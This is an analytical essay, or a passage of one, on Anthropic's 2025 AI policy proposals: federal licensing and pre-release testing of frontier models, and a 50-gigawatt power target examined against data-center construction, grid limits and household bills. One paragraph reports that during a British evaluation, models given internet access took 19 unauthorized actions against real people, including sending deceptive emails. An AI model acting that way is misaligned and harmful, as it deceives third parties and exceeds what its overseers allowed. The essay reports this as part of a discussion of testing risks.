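The White House calls participation voluntary, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company will feel free to refuse after what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank grants that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its objection is that an administration with a record of punishing its opponents is using such power in secret. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model shortly before an election and refuse it to the other.

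Criticism has also come from the right. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

Anthropic's proposal offers better protection. The agency might have to persuade a court before it could punish a company, except in an emergency. It could act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. But the agency also couldn't act on its own assessment of a model's risk, so its experts might see a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed and be unable to act on it.

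In July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a similar plan, the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal system. The bill (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" almost as Anthropic did a month earlier, except that it counts any loss of control of a model, while Anthropic counted only those that cause death or injury.

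### Small developers and slow tests

Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly all the small companies and universities that the Fudan University critics worried about. But some smaller laboratories told Nolan that being left out of the White House framework could lose them business, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

The exemption also creates a safety problem. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, and the amount needed falls by 75% each year, as Amodei has guessed, then after about 20 months a developer could train an equally dangerous one below the threshold of 10^25. Anthropic recognizes this and suggests that lawmakers might later define the threshold by what a model can do. But then someone would have to test small developers' models to find out whether the rules apply.

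Testing also takes time, and the models keep changing. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, so a 30-day review would take nearly half the time between two major models. A report every six months could miss a model entirely. Anthropic says the reports could become more frequent if progress speeds up, but good evaluators are scarce and not all of them can work faster.

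Testing AI models has become risky. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during cybersecurity evaluations, with some safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. In 2025 Anthropic had asked for secure government computing so that agencies could run thorough evaluations, and officials now also need it to contain the models.

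A test just before release can also come too late. Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before selling them, and the White House reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible. If powerful AI first exists inside a company, the government wouldn't test it until the company was ready to release it. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point because it requires risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. But a company could still use such a model for up to six months before having to report on it.

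## Fifty gigawatts of power by 2027

Anthropic's request for 50 additional gigawatts of power "dedicated to the AI industry" by 2027 was the largest of the six and the only one with a deadline. To meet this national target, federal agencies would speed up permits and transmission line approvals, and work with states and towns to ease their permit and approval requirements. The government would also consider spending existing federal funds on energy projects and look for federal land where companies could build power plants and data centers side by side.

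Anthropic warned that without this power, American companies might have to postpone research or move it abroad. Some authoritarian governments were already offering them cheap energy, and a company that kept its model weights in such a country could lose them to theft or coercion.

### How much power that is

A watt measures how fast something uses energy, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At that rate, one gigawatt would supply about 830,000 households, and fifty would supply more than 40 million. New York City needs 11 gigawatts at its peak, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite.

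A power plant's capacity is the most power it can produce at once. *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (Tillmann, 2026) counts 1,370 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, so 50 gigawatts is about 3.6 percent of the total. The country added 43 gigawatts in 2025, which makes the target sound easy.

More than two-thirds of the new capacity was solar, which produces nothing at night, but data centers run around the clock. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, counts only the power that grid operators can rely on when demand is high. By that measure, the country adds barely 15 gigawatts a year. Anthropic's target required about 18 gigawatts a year from March 2025 to the end of 2027 for the AI industry alone.

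### Where the number came from

Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts. It multiplied this by the number of leading developers to get "tens of additional gigawatts", and added that running the finished models would also take substantial power. It didn't show the rest of the calculation. Five developers would need 25 gigawatts for training, and if running the models took the same amount, the total would be 50. The total would be 30 with three developers and 80 with eight.

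Anthropic also didn't say how much power the industry already had, or whether a developer could use the same data center to train models and to serve customers. The dates don't quite match, because Anthropic wrote that the country would need the power "within the next three years", which runs to March 2028, but set the target for 2027.

Anthropic's projection of five gigawatts for training now looks far too high. A 90-day training run for a typical Claude model of 2026 needs at most about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so the run needs about 32,000 chips if training achieves 40 percent of that speed. The largest data center that Epoch AI tracks has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s and uses 1,246 megawatts. At that rate, the training run would need about 35 megawatts including cooling, less than 1 percent of the projection.

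This calculation covers only the final run of a typical released model. Other companies' models and Anthropic's unreleased ones may be larger, but even a run ten times as large would need only about 350 megawatts. Companies also use much more computing power for experiments than for final runs. At each of the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research. If the industry does need 50 gigawatts, most of it will go to experiments and to running models, which Anthropic hardly discussed in the submission.

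### The July 2025 revision

Four months after the submission, Anthropic published a full report on the subject, *Build AI in America* (2025). Its main figure was still 50 gigawatts, but with a different meaning.

| | Submission, March 2025 | *Build AI in America*, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 50 gigawatts, in addition to existing power | At least 50 gigawatts in total |
| Date | By 2027 | By 2028 |
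| One training run in 2027 | About 5 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| One training run in 2028 | Not given | 5 gigawatts |
| All frontier training | "Tens" of gigawatts, with running the models extra | 20 to 25 gigawatts, with running the models about as much or more |

The new target was therefore smaller as well as later. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports an estimate by EPRI, an electricity research institute, and Epoch AI that AI in the United States had about 5 gigawatts of power. If that was roughly the starting point, Anthropic's request fell from 50 new gigawatts to about 45, with an extra year to build them.

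Anthropic supported the new figure with outside forecasts, which the submission had not included. SemiAnalysis expected AI computing equipment in the United States to need 56 gigawatts by 2028, not counting power for cooling. Other forecasts varied so widely that 50 gigawatts was little more than a reasonable minimum.

The report also explains why 2027 was unrealistic. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so one opening in 2028 would need nearly all its permits by 2026. By the same reasoning, one opening at the end of 2027 would have needed them by the end of 2025, nine months after the submission. Connecting a power plant to the grid typically took four to six years, and new transmission lines had taken more than ten years on average.

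Anthropic mainly proposed building on federal land. A company that built on land leased from the Defense or Energy Department could avoid state and local zoning, which can take years. It would need a federal environmental review instead, but the government could do much of that before anyone had chosen a site. Anthropic also pointed to laws that let the Energy Department approve some power lines in place of state regulators. It thought the president could do all this without new powers from Congress.

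In its AI Action Plan, the administration took up the part about permits. Anthropic's statement welcoming the plan didn't mention a national gigawatt target.

### What the deadline has to do with powerful AI

Anthropic based both the energy target and the arrival forecast on the expectation that developers would keep training models with much more compute. If the scaling laws stopped holding, powerful AI would come later and nobody would want a five-gigawatt training run.

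If better methods let developers build powerful AI with less compute, it will arrive early and the training estimate will be too high. Evidence from 2026 suggests this could happen, since AI progress sped up while most Claude models took fairly small training runs. Anthropic cut its estimate for a 2027 training run from five gigawatts to two within four months, and its statements from that summer don't suggest that it expected powerful AI any later as a result.

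If powerful AI had arrived in late 2026, the earliest date in the forecast, hardly anything the government started because of Anthropic's request would have been ready. That date was 20 months after the submission, and a typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once its developer has permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The new power would have been used to run and improve powerful AI.

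That could still matter a lot, because power limits how many copies can work at once. By the chip figures above, one copy of a trillion-weight model writing 100 words a second would use about 0.55 kilowatts, so 25 gigawatts could run about 45 million copies, close to the 50 million geniuses in Amodei's 2026 essay. The true number might be several times smaller, because developers often get less out of their chips when they run a model than when they train one. If powerful AI arrived early, meeting the 2027 deadline wouldn't help invent it, but would be very useful for running a whole country's worth of copies.

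If powerful AI came in 2045 instead, much of the construction would be too early. The power plants would be a smaller problem than the chips, because they last for decades and can serve factories and homes. Chips are far more expensive and age within a few years. Gillett (2026) reports in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts and cost well over $40 billion. Fifty gigawatts at that price would cost about $1.7 trillion.

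The government could limit this risk by preparing sites, permits and power lines and letting companies decide when to fill the buildings. Most of Anthropic's requests were for this kind of preparation. An unused permit costs very little, so the case for faster permits hardly depends on the forecast date, which matters far more to the case for finishing 50 gigawatts by 2027.

### What companies had built by the end of 2026

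Nobody publishes a count of power "dedicated to the AI industry". The best substitute is data center capacity, but estimates of it differ widely. Goldman Sachs covers all US data centers, including those not used for AI. S&P Global (2026) also includes cryptocurrency mining. Epoch AI counts only large AI sites, some of which are outside the US.

| Source | What it counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
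| Goldman Sachs | New US data centers in 2025 | 8.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | New US data centers due in 2026, as of May | 13.6 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | New US data centers due in 2026, as of June | 21 |
| Epoch AI | 99 large AI data centers worldwide, November 2026, including cooling | 20.4 |
| S&P Global | Grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025, including crypto mining | 64.4 |

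Goldman's figures imply that the country will have added about 22 gigawatts of data centers of every kind in 2025 and 2026. Using the SemiAnalysis figure for 2026 instead raises the total to about 30. Not all of this is for AI, so Anthropic's target will probably be less than half met with a year to go.

Epoch AI's list also allows a rough estimate of the US total. In September its sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the longer November list covers half, the world total is about 40 gigawatts, and if two-thirds of that is in the United States, the US total is about 27 gigawatts. The half and the two-thirds are guesses, but the US total would have to be nearly twice as large to reach even the easier target of July 2025.

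Goldman expects 36.3 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027, which would bring the three-year total to about 58. It warns that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years is likely to open on time. If half of the 2027 capacity were delayed, the three-year total would be about 40 gigawatts.

No single site comes close to five gigawatts. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has 1,246 megawatts for its computers, or about 1.6 gigawatts with cooling. The second largest is the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace a five-gigawatt site would open in the spring of 2028. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists no site larger than a Microsoft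 campus in Wisconsin, which should reach only 2,263 megawatts that year. A developer could still train one model across several sites, so a training run could use more power than any single site has.

### What held up the rest

Gillett argues that the United States generates plenty of electricity and that the hard part is getting it to data centers. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data centers in a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027, then delay it to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner.

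Many developers have responded by building their own gas plants next to their data centers. Large gas turbines can take years to arrive, so smaller engines and fuel cells have met much of the demand. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days this way. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

On-site power still needs permits, as Oracle found in New Mexico. It planned a campus with two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators doubted that the plants would stay below it. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells in April 2026, but those also needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land. Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis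 expected no power there until 2029.

That case comes from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), whose main point is more optimistic. Knuhtsen et al. argue that most supposedly canceled projects were never serious. In Texas, companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Over six months, Knuhtsen et al. had changed their own 2026 forecast for the biggest technology companies' data centers by only about 1 percent.

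Anthropic's measures might have shortened some of these delays. But faster permitting doesn't increase the supply of transformers or trained electricians, and it's doubtful that a national target would have made the 2027 date achievable. Anthropic's fear that companies would move abroad hasn't come true on a large scale, since the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States.

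### Household bills and Anthropic's pledge

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills in two ways. Utilities may build new lines for them and spread the cost among all customers. In seven states, customers are paying $4.4 billion for such upgrades from 2022 to 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. New demand also raises the market price of electricity for everyone. In a region that uses 100 gigawatts, a data center that raised the price by $1 per megawatt-hour would cost the other customers about $876 million a year.

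US electricity prices rose 7.1 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and the Kleinman Center notes that several reports attribute the increase mainly to very large AI data centers. Ostrovsky finds the evidence mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in states with many data centers, perhaps because utilities could spread fixed costs over more sales. More recently, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 percent. Data centers accounted for up to a quarter of that rise, though some observers blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts.

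SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover the electricity price increases its data centers cause. The company's announcement, *Covering electricity price increases*, says it will pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and try to bring enough new power online to match their use. Where it can't, it says it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the effect on prices. It also promises to cut its data centers' power use when demand peaks.

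The part of the pledge about grid upgrades is easy to check because utilities bill for them. The effect on market prices is much harder to calculate, since it requires estimating what electricity would have cost without the data center. The pledge directly covers only data centers that Anthropic develops with partners. For capacity it leases in existing ones, the company is still "exploring further ways" to help. The 50 gigawatts were for the whole industry, so one company's pledge covers only part of the harm.

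### The November votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

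Knuhtsen and colleagues had argued in June that such restrictions rarely matter, because they mostly cover places where nobody was seriously planning to build. When Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, the state had less than 5 megawatts of projects. But Texas has 15 of Epoch AI's tracked sites, more than any other state. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a halt until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a tax break for data centers that may cost the state $3.3 billion.

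The votes are also a problem for Anthropic's plan to use federal land, which was attractive partly because companies could avoid local zoning, the way many towns influence what gets built. A government might justify overruling a town that didn't want a data center if powerful AI were about to determine the balance of power between nations. That would be much harder to justify if the technology were twenty years away and the developer had time to look for a willing town.

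### Gas and the risk of building too much

A short deadline favors gas plants, because companies can install them quickly and run them at any hour. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, reports that US gas capacity in development has risen 50 percent to 378 gigawatts, driven by data centers. Much of that capacity may never start operating. In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic had suggested that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the cheapest choices for training sites over the next few years.

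Data centers have had a small effect on the climate so far, producing less than 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. They can harm their neighbors more immediately. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, near the first Colossus data center in Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines. With a later deadline, companies would have more time to wait for a grid connection or cleaner equipment.

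Investors in the boom could also lose money. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest announced projects came from companies that had never built a data center. But forecasters have mostly been too cautious. BloombergNEF, for example, raised its forecast for 2030 by 52 percent in seven months, to 118 gigawatts.

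If demand collapsed, households could pay for unused power plants and lines through their bills. Utilities increasingly guard against this by making developers post large deposits or commit to paying for power whether or not they use it. These contracts protect the public better than any forecast of powerful AI could, because they work even if the forecast is wrong.

### Asking for speed while warning about it

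In the same document, Anthropic asked the government to help build the power supply for much larger AI models and warned that AI was becoming more able to help with biological weapons. Eight months later, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would spend $50 billion on its own data centers in Texas and New York. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was saying that AI was advancing too fast, and the company had postponed training its next model.

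Anthropic's best defense is that it was arguing about where companies would build AI, not whether they would. *Build AI in America* notes that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. If the data centers will be built somewhere anyway, they are safer in a country whose government can inspect them and whose companies might accept rules. Besides making models more capable, companies can also use the power for safety research or to run an existing model for more customers.

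This defense is only partly convincing. More American power would probably lead to more AI in total, because developers who can't power a project at home don't always move it abroad. It would also help all of Anthropic's American competitors, so slowing down wouldn't become easier for any of them. Once the data centers exist, a pause becomes more expensive, and a company paying for idle chips has a strong reason to end it early.

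Anthropic could have reduced the conflict by tying the energy request to its request for testing. For example, the government could have offered federal land only to developers that let it examine their most capable models. That would have given officials some influence over the companies before the data centers were built. In March 2025, Anthropic put the two requests in separate parts of its submission and attached no safety conditions to the energy request.
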